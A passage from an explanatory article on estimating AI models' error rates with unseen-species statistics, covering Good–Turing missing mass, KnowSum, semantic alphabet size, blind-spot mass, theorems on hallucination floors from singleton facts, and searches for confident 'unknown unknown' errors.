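Ecologists avoid this problem by counting the traps or surveys in which a species appears instead of individual animals. Chao and Colwell describe Chao2, a version of the estimator for such data that requires only that the traps or surveys be independent. In Eriksson's example, butterflies gather in groups, so the specimens are not independent, but the days of trapping are. A tester could likewise count the users who ask about each topic.

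The distribution must also stay the same between the sample and the period the tester wants to predict. Efron and Thisted warn that their estimates would fail if the newly discovered works of Shakespeare were all business letters. Seasonal changes in the topics users ask about would cause the same problem.

If the tester oversampled some strata, as in Neyman allocation, the raw counts don't reflect how often users ask about each topic. The tester can estimate the missing mass within each stratum and weight the results by each stratum's share of queries, provided each topic belongs to only one stratum.

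Finally, every topic must have some chance of entering the sample. If a privacy filter deletes every query that names a private person, those queries produce neither singletons nor doubletons, so the estimates would be the same whether the filter removed ten topics or a million. The same is true of questions that people never ask the assistant because they expect a bad answer. No estimator based on the sample can detect such topics, although a second list compiled differently might reveal some of them.

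### When unseen topics matter

A missing mass of 60% does not bias the overall error rate, because every query had the same chance of selection. Even if all 1,000 queries concerned different topics, making the estimated missing mass 100%, the error rate would still be unbiased. Its standard error would still be 0.98 points, because the formula depends only on the number of queries and the error rate.

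This works because the singletons represent all the other rare topics. Suppose the assistant gets 108 of the 1,000 queries wrong: 90 of the 600 singletons and 18 of the other 400. A singleton is a query whose topic the rest of the sample missed, so 90/600, or 15%, estimates the error rate on queries about unseen topics. The error rate on the other queries, 18/400 or 4.5%, estimates the rate for topics already in the sample.

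Missing mass does matter if the tester turns the sample into a fixed list of topics. Suppose the tester keeps the 700 topics and from then on grades only new queries about them. The list omits about 60% of queries, so the coverage error is

0.60 × (4.5% − 15%) = −6.3 percentage points

The test would give an error rate of 4.5% instead of 10.8%. Doubling the sample to get a longer list would help only a little. Even if the rare topics were all equally likely, the missing mass would fall only from 60% to about 49%. The tester could avoid the problem by keeping the original 1,000 queries, including the singletons, and running them on each new model. They would remain a random sample of the queries from that period, though they would gradually become outdated.

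Missing mass also matters when a tester wants an error rate for every stratum. Suppose the tester sorts the 1,000 queries into strata by language, subject and documentation, and 90 of the strata contain exactly one query. By the Good–Turing estimator, about 9% of all queries belong to strata that have no query in the sample. The tester has no data for those strata, although this does not affect the overall error rate from a random sample.

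The number of unseen topics matters most for the fact-weighted error rate, which counts every fact equally. If each topic stands for one fact, the sample has missed at least 3,000 of 3,700 facts, or 81%. With the 30,000 very rare topics described earlier, it has missed 98%. The 15% error rate on singletons can't be applied to the missed facts, because rare topics that people ask about more often are more likely to become singletons. The rarest topics could have a much higher error rate without much effect on the sample. To estimate the fact-weighted rate, a tester must sample from a list of the facts themselves, such as a public register of every licensed bus company.

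## What have unseen-species estimators shown about AI systems?

Unseen-species estimators need only counts, so researchers can apply them to AI systems as easily as to butterflies. They first have to decide what to treat as a species and what to treat as a draw, and those choices determine whether the result is relevant to errors.

| Application | Species | Draw |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text | A string of 50 tokens from the training text | One such string in a model's output |
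| KnowSum | A theorem or a disease | One name in a model's list |
| Semantic alphabet size | An answer with its own meaning | One reply to the same prompt |
| Blind-spot mass | A combination of conditions | One sensor recording or hospital admission |

### Memorised text

Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, studied how much of its training text a language model can repeat word for word. They prompted open models with snippets of Wikipedia and searched the output for strings of 50 tokens that also appear in the training text. One billion tokens of output from GPT-Neo 6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, contained 591,475 different memorised strings.

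Researchers estimated how many more strings would follow by using the Good–Turing estimator to simulate the next draw, updating the counts and repeating. This gave a lower bound of about 3.6 million strings. When they generated 500 times as much output, they found more than 30 million, over eight times the bound. Chao1 and two other estimators gave worse bounds.

The extrapolation also misjudged which of two models had memorised more. From a billion tokens of output, it estimated 4.4 million memorised strings for the smaller Pythia 1.4B, more than for GPT-Neo 6B. When the models generated far more text, Pythia began to repeat itself sooner, and GPT-Neo turned out to have memorised more.

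This is a rare case in which researchers checked a long extrapolation against real data. The results do not measure accuracy, because a memorised string can be true, false or neither.

### How KnowSum counts theorems and diseases

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, extrapolate from what a model lists to what it could list. Their method, KnowSum, has five steps:

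1. Ask the model for the same kind of list many times. The plan was 30,000 requests for 20 theorems and 3,000 requests for 50 diseases. The theorem prompt asks for variety and for rare examples.
2. Discard every answer without a match in a reference source. For theorems, these are Wikipedia, MathSciNet and ProofWiki, and for diseases, the Disease Ontology.
3. Merge different names for the same thing, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "Theorem of Pythagoras".
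4. Count how many theorems or diseases appear once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Estimate how many new ones would appear in 100 times as many further answers, using a smoothed version of Good and Toulmin's formula.

The next table gives the results for nine models, all now old. The last column is the approximate number of mathematical answers that passed the check, calculated from the count and share of each model's most common answer. These answers include lemmas, laws and similar results as well as theorems.

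| Model | Theorems listed | Estimated total | Diseases listed | Estimated total | Valid mathematical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 | 490,000 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 | 430,000 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 | 17,000 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 | 540,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 | 95,000 |
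| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 | 540,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 | 460,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 | 570,000 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 | 92,000 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20% to 50% of their knowledge, and that including an estimate of the rest can change how the models rank. For example, GPT-4o listed fewer theorems than GPT-3.5 Turbo but has a higher estimated total. The same method gives a Llama model with 3 billion parameters an estimated total more than six times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

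### Knowledge or variety?

Part of that gap probably comes from unequal numbers of requests. Li and colleagues write that they queried every model 30,000 times for theorems, but the counts in their appendix suggest that Claude received only about 5,000 requests. Claude named three theorems exactly 4,994 times each, and its 92,000 valid answers would average about 18 per list over 5,000 lists. It also named six diseases exactly 1,086 times each, which suggests about 1,086 requests for diseases instead of 3,000.

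Fewer requests cannot explain the whole gap, however. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash evidently received 30,000 requests, because they named the Pythagorean theorem 29,999 and 30,000 times, respectively. Yet they listed only 148 and 100 different theorems. Mistral 7B listed 753, although it gave only a tiny fraction as many valid answers.

DeepSeek and Gemini seem to have given nearly the same list every time. A model that knew 2,000 theorems but always listed the same 20 would get an estimated total of 20, because no theorem would appear only a few times. A model that knew 300 and listed 20 of them at random each time would get an estimate of about 300.

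Another test by the researchers supports this explanation. They asked each model 1,000 times to describe a real or imagined use of language models, and accepted any answer. DeepSeek described 17 different uses and Gemini 21, compared with 658 for Mistral. Li and colleagues attribute the low counts to more deterministic output. Claude described 696, the most of any model, so its repetitive theorem lists do not reflect a general lack of variety.

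The estimated total also rose when the researchers gave the model clearer instructions, asked for longer lists or sampled its words more randomly. These changes don't add knowledge to a model, so KnowSum estimates how many valid names a model would list with a particular prompt and settings. That number may still partly reflect knowledge when two models behave alike. For instance, the larger Llama model scored higher than the smaller one on both theorems and diseases.

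### How far KnowSum extrapolates

Li and colleagues checked their estimates by hiding part of the data and predicting how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were close for hidden parts up to three times as large as the visible part. But they did not check the factor of 100 used for the published totals. Orlitsky and colleagues found that the reliable range grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, and the natural logarithm of 600,000, the number of answers, is about 13.

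The formula itself shows why a factor of 100 is risky. For seven of the nine models, the researchers estimated unseen theorems from the numbers that appeared one to eight times. With f₁ for theorems that appeared once, f₂ for twice and so on, their formula works out as

unseen theorems ≈ 7.7f₁ − 26.4f₂ + 52.4f₃ − 65.2f₄ + 52.0f₅ − 25.9f₆ + 7.4f₇ − 0.9f₈

KnowSum estimates 81 unseen theorems for Claude. If Claude had named one rare theorem four times instead of three, that estimate would have fallen by about 118 (52.4 + 65.2), more than the estimate itself.

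Li and colleagues chose a factor of 100 because their estimates hardly changed beyond about 80. But the estimates would level off no matter how many theorems remained unseen, because the weights in the formula approach fixed values as the factor grows. These values are 8, 28, 56, 70, 56, 28, 8 and 1, with alternating signs.

Some of KnowSum's estimates are impossible because a category comes out smaller than one of its subcategories. The estimates for DeepSeek are 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical results of all kinds, including theorems. For Gemini, the figures are 515 and 478. The estimates for Mistral are 1,723 diseases that affect particular parts of the body but only 1,276 human diseases altogether.

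Another problem is that the researchers count a disease three times if a model gives its name and two synonyms. In the formula above, an item that appears three times has almost seven times the weight of one that appears once. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) describes an extreme case of such repetition, in which every item comes in an unbroken run of at least two. Suppose runs of two, three and four are equally likely, and almost every run brings a new item. The next draw is then new about a third of the time, but there are hardly any singletons, so the Good–Turing estimate is close to zero.

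KnowSum also can't give an error rate, because it discards wrong answers before counting. The share of discarded answers can't be used instead, because correct answers can fail the check if the reference sources lack them, and wrong answers can pass. For example, Mistral's third most common "theorem" was "List of Theorems", the title of a web page. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may know a theorem's name without understanding the theorem.

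### Counting the answers to one question

If a language model has learned the answer to a question, it will usually repeat that answer when asked again, but otherwise it may give several different ones. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) estimate how many different answers a model might give to the same question, which they call the semantic alphabet size. Replies with different wording count as the same answer if each implies the other.

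If n replies contain k different answers, f₁ of which appear once, the Good–Turing version of the estimate is

alphabet size ≈ kn/(n − f₁)

Suppose a tester asks the invented assistant ten times when a village bus leaves. Five replies give 7:40, two give 8:10, and the other three each give a time that appears only once. The sample contains five different answers, and the estimated total is 5 × 10/(10 − 3), or about seven. If all ten replies differ, the formula divides by zero.

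McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate, which measures how strongly the replies overlap in meaning. This second estimate is 3 if the replies fall into three completely separate groups, and lower if the groups partly overlap. They use the larger of the two estimates, or the second one alone if every reply is different.

One study compared eleven ways to flag wrong answers, using ten replies per question from five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. Allowing for uncertainty, the overlap estimate ranked between first and third, and the combined estimate between first and fourth. The Good–Turing estimate on its own ranked between seventh and eleventh, as did counting the different answers. The good results therefore seem to come from measuring overlap, not from estimating unseen answers.

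*Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced SHADE, a later method that also combines the two kinds of estimate. The researchers treated the number of different answers in 100 replies as the true number. From ten replies, SHADE's estimate was off by 3.0 answers on average, compared with 3.7 for a simple count. But the simple count was slightly better at flagging errors. It gave a wrong answer a higher score than a right one in 70% of comparisons, against 69% for SHADE and 50% for guessing. SHADE did best with only five replies per question.

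Even a perfect estimate of the number of different answers would miss some errors. If the assistant gave the same wrong departure time ten times, the estimate would be one. A high estimate doesn't always indicate error either, because a question can have many right answers. McCabe and colleagues give the example of naming a piece by Beethoven, who wrote several hundred.

The variety of answers could still help a tester estimate an error rate, because the tester can measure variety without a reference answer. A flag based on variety could replace the automatic grader in prediction-powered inference. Suppose the flag catches 60% of the invented assistant's wrong answers and wrongly flags 20% of its other replies. It would then rank a wrong answer above a right one in 70% of comparisons, counting ties as half. With the best λ and a large number of ungraded replies, 1,000 expert labels would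 give about as precise an estimate as 1,090 labels without the flag. This gain is small, given that the tester must ask every question ten times.

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) link unseen answers to errors more directly in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*. Their method samples several replies to a question and returns a set of possible answers, adding an "everything else" entry when the missing mass suggests that the right answer may not have appeared. They use questions with known answers to set a cut-off so that a chosen share of the sets contains the right answer, either by name or under "everything else".

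On arithmetic problems, the method's sets contained the correct answer 95% of the time, matching the target. Only 16% of them included the "everything else" entry, compared with 61% and 70% for adapted versions of two earlier methods. Sets with this entry are less useful because they cover every possible answer and so are always right.

The guarantee holds on average for new questions of the same kind as those used to set the cut-off, so a cut-off set with well-documented questions would guarantee nothing about undocumented ones. If the assistant confidently repeated one wrong answer to undocumented questions, it would produce small sets without the right answer far more often than the chosen rate.

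### Blind-spot mass and the 95% figure

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, ask how often a deployed system will meet conditions that were rare in its data. They studied wearable sensors that recognise activities such as walking or climbing stairs. A state might be a combination of activity, sensor tilt and intensity of movement. If P(x) is the probability of state x and N(x) is the number of times it appears in the data, then

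blind-spot mass B(τ) = the sum of P(x) over all states with N(x) < τ

With τ = 1, this is the missing mass. With τ = 5, it also includes states that appear one to four times. Overall accuracy then splits into two parts:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-represented states + B × accuracy on the others

This is the same calculation as the coverage error formula, with B in place of the omitted share W. Pal and colleagues describe it as a ceiling on accuracy, but it sets one only if accuracy on rare states has a known upper limit. If B is 95% and the error rate on well-represented states is 2%, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 95.1%. A model may handle an unfamiliar combination well if it has learned each part separately.

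The researchers report a blind-spot mass of about 95% at τ = 5 for two very different data sets. The first has 1,674 short sensor recordings of 12 activities, and the second has 275 hospital admissions, where the state is the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. They take the match as evidence that the problem is general.

The calculated figure depends on how finely the states are defined. Three definitions were used for a public sensor data set with 1,533 recordings. A state that appears fewer than five times can account for at most four recordings, which limits the figure the calculation can produce.

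| Definition of a state | Number of states | Highest possible blind-spot mass at τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | 14 | 4% |
| Activity and tilt | 44 | 11% |
| Activity, tilt and intensity | 78 | 20% |

To reach 95% with their own 1,674 recordings, they must have divided 12 activities into at least 397 states, with about four recordings each. Dividing the activities more finely would raise the figure to 100%, and dividing them more coarsely would lower it to zero. The match between the two data sets is therefore weak evidence of a general pattern.

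The choice of states also changes the blind-spot mass for the 1,000 queries to the invented assistant, although the assistant's error rate remains 10.8%. If the states are the four strata of documentation, the blind-spot mass at τ = 5 is zero, because even the smallest stratum has about 50 queries. If the states are the 700 topics, it is at least 72%, because 600 topics appear once and 60 appear twice.

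Although the paper presents blind-spot mass as a Good–Turing method, Pal and colleagues calculate their results with plug-in frequencies, the simple sample shares that give unseen states no weight. Written with the number of states that appear once, twice and so on, the two methods differ by one term:

plug-in: B(τ) ≈ (f₁ + 2f₂ + … + (τ − 1)f_(τ−1))/n

Good–Turing: B(τ) ≈ (f₁ + 2f₂ + … + τf_τ)/n

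For the assistant's 700 topics, the plug-in estimate at τ = 1 is zero, while Good–Turing gives 60%. At τ = 2, the plug-in estimate is 60% and Good–Turing gives 72%. The plug-in figure of 95% is therefore probably slightly too low for the states the researchers chose, but the choice of states matters much more than this error.

### Amounts of knowledge and rates of error

The estimates of memorised text and KnowSum's totals measure only how much a model can produce. A model could list every known theorem and still answer most questions about them wrongly. Blind-spot mass is the share of cases in which a system has little data to rely on, but testers must grade replies in those cases to find the error rate. The variety of a model's answers gives some information about errors, but researchers learned how much only by comparing it with graded answers.

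For theorems, a tester can estimate a model's error rate by random sampling, without an unseen-species estimator. The reference sources that Li and colleagues used contain 2,558 theorems. A tester could draw 400 of these at random, ask a model to state each one and grade the replies. The share of wrong statements would estimate the fact-weighted error rate for that list, with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. The estimate would cover theorems that the model never lists unprompted, and it would not depend on how varied the model's lists are.

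## Do facts seen once in training set a floor on errors?

Unseen-species estimators also work on a model's training text. If many facts appear there only once, the text probably omits many others, and the model can only guess at those. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) turned this idea into a theorem. Under certain conditions, a model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. An estimate based on this theorem would need no test questions or grading, so it would be especially useful for facts that are hard to check.

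### The premises

One of Kalai and Vempala's examples is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. Nobody who missed the post could work this out from other facts. The theorem, which has five premises, applies to arbitrary facts like this one.

1. Every statement outside the training text is equally likely to be true, and the model has no way to tell which ones are.
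2. False statements vastly outnumber true ones.
3. The training documents are independent random draws from a source that never changes. Each contains at most one fact, and none contains an error.
4. The model writes freely, without a question or other prompt.
5. The model is calibrated.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, we can group statements by how likely the model is to produce each one. The model is calibrated if, in every group, the source of the training text produces the statements with the same average probability as the model does.

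Suppose half of the facts in the training documents appear only once. By the Good–Turing estimator, about half of new documents from the same source would state facts missing from the training text. A calibrated model must therefore assign about half of its probability to statements outside the training text. Nearly all such statements are false, so about half of what the model writes is false.

These errors concern facts the model never saw. The model could make them even if it perfectly remembered every fact it saw once, because those facts are used only to estimate how much the training text missed.

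A model that only repeated its training documents would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated, because half of new documents will state facts to which it gives no probability. The theorem matters because ordinary training tends to produce calibrated models. The first stage of training, which produces what is called a base model, rewards giving high probability to real text. If a base model gave too little probability to some large group of statements, correcting this would improve its training score.

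### The bound

With probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem gives

error rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 3r/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

- The error rate is the share of the model's statements that are false.
- The singleton share is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents.
- Miscalibration runs from 0 for a calibrated model to 1.
- r is the number of true statements for every false one.
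- n is the number of training documents, and the last term allows for chance in the Good–Turing estimate.

Suppose half of 100 million lunch posts are singletons, miscalibration is 5 percentage points, and there are a million false statements for every true one. At 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the last two terms together subtract less than 0.1 points, so the floor is 44.9%.

Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated model that repeats known facts and picks the rest of its statements at random, in the right proportions. Its error rate is no higher than the singleton share, so no theorem with these premises could set a much higher floor.

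The floor is low for facts repeated often in the training data. Kalai and Vempala expect most scholarly references to appear several times in a large corpus, on authors' websites and in indexes, so they attribute invented references to other causes, such as limited model capacity. They also see no statistical reason for errors on facts that follow a rule, such as 572 < 120,523.

### Birthdays and abstention

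In 2025, Kalai, Vempala, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang extended the theorem to questions and abstentions. In their OpenAI paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The 20% is a share of training examples, not of people. Suppose 1,000 training examples give the birthdays of 300 people, 200 of whom appear once and 100 eight times. Two thirds of the people appear only once, but the singleton rate in the theorem is 200/1,000, or 20%. Examples in which the reply is "I don't know" count towards the total but not as singletons.

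The proof compares generating answers with the simpler task of deciding whether a given answer is valid. Half of the answers in this task are correct and half are random errors. The model can do the task by accepting any answer to which it assigns more than a certain probability. The paper shows that a base model's error rate when generating answers is at least about twice its error rate on this task. For a birthday missing from the training data, the model can do no better than chance and is wrong half the time. Doubling that gives an error rate near 100% on such birthdays, and the singleton rate estimates how often they come up.

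With 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

where s is the singleton rate, m the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N the number of training examples. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so 2/m is only 0.5 points. This is a large improvement on the 2024 theorem, in which 3r/δ would be 3 × (1/364)/0.01, or 82 points, leaving no floor at all.

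The next table shows the result for a perfectly calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20%. The last column gives an upper limit for one calibrated model, which memorises the answers it has seen, matches the abstention rate in the training data and otherwise guesses at random.

| Birthday examples in training | Allowance for chance | Floor for any calibrated model | Upper limit for the memorising model |
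|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 points | 18.9% | 20.0% |

With 100,000 examples, the formula gives no floor. The rule that 20% singletons mean at least 20% errors is therefore a good approximation only for very large collections of one kind of fact.

### Innovation instead of calibration

The theorem leaves open whether a model could avoid errors by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that, under the first two premises, giving up calibration is not enough. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to innovations, meaning statements outside its training data. Since the training data contain no errors, every false statement is an innovation. Conversely, nearly every innovation is false, because the model cannot pick out the few true statements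 it has not seen.

Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and M the number of possible statements outside the training data. Each unseen statement has at most a K/M chance of being true. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δM))

If K is a million, M is a billion and δ is 5%, the expression in brackets is 98%. A model with an innovation rate of 30% would then have an error rate of at least 29.4%, whether or not it was calibrated.

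Das and Srivastava also connect innovation to missing mass, but this result is much weaker. They prove only that a calibrated model's innovation rate is at least the missing mass divided by K + 1. With a million true statements, a missing mass of 20% guarantees an innovation rate of just 0.00002%. But they do not need Kalai and Vempala's assumption that unseen statements are also equally frequent on average. Without that assumption, the 2024 floor disappears as the corpus grows, in this example by about 1,000 documents.

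A developer can measure innovation directly by generating statements and checking whether they appear in the training data. Das and Srivastava tried this with n-gram models, which choose each word from the few words before it. When they trained the models on invented biographical records, the innovation rate exactly equalled the error rate. They then used 2,350 real customer reviews, and the two rates were again close. But in this test, people and language models judged only whether each generated text could be a review, not whether it was true.

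Applied to an assistant, the measure would count a correct deduction or a rewording of a known fact as an innovation. Das and Srivastava partly address the rewording problem by also trying a version that ignores statements very similar in meaning to a training example. They leave open whether innovation correlates with errors in modern language models.

### Experiments that vary the singleton share

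Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theorem in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often facts repeat. ("Monofact" is another word for singleton.) They trained each model on 10,000 random draws, with repeats, from film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. The models were bigrams, which predict each item from only the one before it. A typical error would be to give a real film the wrong director.

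As the singleton share rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. That is about half the error rate that the singleton share alone would predict. Miscalibration also rose with the singleton share, and the theorem subtracts it from that share to get the lower bound on errors. For the bound to hold at a singleton share of 100%, miscalibration must have been at least about 50 points.

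The researchers then fine-tuned, or further trained, four small language models (two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2) on 10,000 synthetic biographies. The singleton share ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again made fewer false statements when it was lower.

They also changed the error rate without changing the singleton share. With the share at 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training, and the smaller T5 model produced about 40% fewer false biographies. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. The repetition made the model overconfident about some facts, so it generated unfamiliar ones less often. Repetition at the end of training made the GPT-2 models worse, but repetition at the start reduced their errors by 8–10%.

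Miao and Kearns decided against using the bound as an equation to predict error rates because the coefficients varied too much with model type, model size and data. Instead, they treat the theorem as a guide to the direction of the effect.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when unseen facts are not arbitrary. They fine-tuned two larger models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose a material's chemical formula from its properties and the elements in it. A singleton here was a set of elements that appeared once in training. The researchers varied the singleton share from 0 to 100% in 10-point steps and tested the models on materials that entered a public database later.

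More singletons led to more correct formulas for these new materials. On held-out materials from the older database, gpt-oss-20b produced more correct new formulas and more false ones. This conflicts with the first premise of the theorem, under which a model would almost never be right about something it had not seen. Chemistry has patterns, so some unseen formulas are much more plausible than others. If each plausible formula had a 50% chance of being right, a model would make one discovery for every false proposal. If the chance were 20%, it would make one discovery for every four false proposals.

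Calibration mattered here too. When gpt-oss-20b trained on the same examples three or five times instead of once, its calibration error rose with the singleton share, but the number of correct formulas no longer did.

### Users' questions and training documents

A tester who uses the bound as an estimate assumes that users ask about facts as often as training documents state them. Suppose a base model has memorised every birthday in its training text and guesses the rest, and the missing mass is 20%. The model gets about 5% of answers wrong if 5% of users' questions concern people whose birthdays are missing, and about half wrong if half of the questions do. The 20% is a poor estimate in both cases, and in the first case the error rate is below it.

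OpenAI's paper concedes that the assumption is unrealistic and argues that error rates may be even higher when it fails. This is plausible for users who ask about obscure people, but those who mostly ask about Einstein would see fewer errors. Kalai and Vempala's 2024 paper allows for both higher and lower error rates. A prompt that already contains the relevant facts can make errors unnecessary, while a request to name "the 15 Elves of San Salami" has no true answer.

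Test questions do not resemble a random sample of training text. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* reports that between 39% and 55% of the key phrases in three question sets never occur in the training corpus it searched. Some of these phrases are just unusual wordings, such as "completion of tower of london", so the figures do not measure how many facts are missing.

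### Copies and filters

Developers usually remove duplicates from training text, which can greatly change the singleton share. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 statements, in which 200 facts appear once and 400 appear twice. The singleton share is 20%. After the developer removes the duplicates, 600 statements remain and the share is 100%, although the facts are the same. If the developer instead added a second copy of the whole corpus, the share would fall to zero.

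The Good–Turing estimate is valid only for independent mentions, so the tester would have to count mentions before any cleaning and recognise when one website had copied another. Filtering out local forums causes a different problem because it deletes facts about villages and clubs without leaving singletons, much as a privacy filter hides topics in a query log.

Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real training data contain duplicates and are not independent draws, but they reply that models would make errors even under ideal conditions. That supports the theorem as an explanation of why errors occur, but it does not make the singleton share of a real corpus a reliable estimate. They also note that miscalibration as they define it, which the tester would have to subtract, may be impossible to compute in practice.

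### Abstention and search

The floor applies to base models, but people mostly use models that developers have trained further. OpenAI's paper rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A system could answer from a fixed database, use a calculator for sums and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors but would be poorly calibrated in the theorem's sense. Further training can also reduce errors while making a model less calibrated. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good replies.

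The singleton share, like any other count of facts in training text, cannot show how often a model will abstain after this further training.

Search changes which facts count as missing. Das and Srivastava suggest treating the training data and the searchable documents as one large corpus. A bus timetable on a single web page then counts as seen, provided the search can reach it. The model can still make errors when it goes beyond both sources. OpenAI's paper adds that most tests still reward guessing when a search finds nothing, because they give no credit for abstaining.

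### Facts that models guess or forget

Even with the right distribution of queries, the bound would be a poor estimate of the invented assistant's error rate. Suppose its training text contains every documented fact and no undocumented ones. The missing mass among its users' queries is then 5%, so the theorem suggests a floor of about 5%, while the true error rate is 10.8%.

| Source of errors | Theorem for a base model | Invented assistant |
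|---|---|---|
| Documented facts | No prediction | 7.8 points |
| Undocumented facts | About 5 points | 3.0 points |
| Total | At least about 5% | 10.8% |

The assistant makes fewer errors on undocumented facts than the theorem predicts because it abstains on some questions and infers the answers to others. Most of its errors concern facts that are in its training text but that it failed to learn or recall. If search halved the errors on documented facts and the assistant declined every undocumented question, its error rate would be 3.9%, which is below the supposed floor.

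Kalai and Vempala say they study only one cause of errors. Their theorem also applies separately to different types of fact, so a developer with access to the training text could compare their singleton shares and test the types with the highest shares most thoroughly. But scholarly references would probably have a low singleton share and get little testing, even though Smith and colleagues found that models recall them poorly on rare topics.

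## Can errors that nobody has looked for be counted?

A random sample of 1,000 queries gives a good estimate of the overall error rate, but it can easily miss rare kinds of error. If one kind affects one query in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that the sample does not contain it. Testers therefore also search for errors deliberately. This can find errors that a random sample would miss, but it is harder to estimate how many remain from a deliberate search than from a random sample.

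### Errors made with confidence

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) divides a model's errors into two types. A known unknown is an error in a case where the model had low confidence, so a tester would know to check it. An unknown unknown is an error the model makes confidently and its testers have not thought to look for.

If the invented assistant always gives the same wrong time for a village bus, for example, nothing draws attention to the error. Such errors also occur on well-known subjects. In the tests of LLaMA-3-8B described earlier, wrong answers that resembled correct recall were more common for popular entities.

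Attenberg and colleagues gave the example of a program that detects hate speech on web pages so that advertisers can avoid those pages. Fewer than 0.1% of pages contain hate speech. If the program classifies 95% of each type of page correctly, it misses hate speech on about one page in 20,000. A tester who checked random pages would find about 1,000 false alarms for each missed case.

The researchers instead paid people to find pages that the program got wrong. Workers received one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for an error, depending on how confident the program's wrong answer was. At first, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the program had flagged, because these were easier to find. The researchers then created a separate task for finding hate speech that the program had missed.

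In the final version, 27% of the pages that workers submitted were errors, compared with 9% in a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each confidence level. For a program that detected adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. That program had been 100% confident that the page was harmless in a quarter of the errors that workers found.

### Automatic searches

Later researchers had algorithms choose which cases a person should check. Most of this work used classifiers, which sort items into a few fixed categories and are much simpler than current language models. Its results are mainly of historical interest, but the methods and their problems also apply to factual questions.

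Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, group items with similar features and confidence scores. Their algorithm first has a person check one item from each group. It then selects more items from groups that have produced many errors, but also returns to groups with few checks. In one test, they trained a classifier on pictures of black dogs and of cats that were not black, so it labelled many white and brown dogs as cats. The algorithm soon selected mostly from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs.

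This works only if errors occur in clusters and the available features reveal them. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that otherwise no algorithm could do better than a blind search. In three of their four data sets, they created the clusters themselves by removing certain items from the training data. Factual errors may cluster less neatly. A wrong answer about one village bus may be a reason to check other local timetables, but a wrong birthday gives little indication of which other birthdays the model has wrong.

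A search that follows clusters can also keep finding nearly the same error. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, found that the best possible search of this kind returned mostly pictures of striped cats near a cage. They proposed a score that rewards variety:

score = Σ cₓ × (similarity of item x to the nearest error found)

The sum includes every item in the test set, and cₓ is the classifier's confidence about item x. A second picture of a cat near a cage adds little to the score, while an error in a new area adds more. Their search scored higher than the earlier kind.

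However, the much simpler method of checking the least confident predictions first did better still. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, repeated Bansal and Weld's search on 1,000 random samples from each of the same four data sets, with 100 checks per sample. The simpler method scored higher on all four. It found more errors, and the score rewards errors that are close to confident predictions even if the classifier was unsure about the errors themselves. Lakkaraju and colleagues had found their own search better than this simple method, so the ranking seems to depend on the classifier and the measure of success.

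Maurer and Bennette also objected to counting every error above the usual threshold of 65% confidence as an unknown unknown. A model that is 70% confident should be wrong 30% of the time, so finding such errors is not necessarily surprising. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) therefore divides the number of errors found by the number that the model's confidence implies. If a tester checks 100 answers given with 90% confidence and finds 25 errors instead of the expected ten, the ratio is 2.5.

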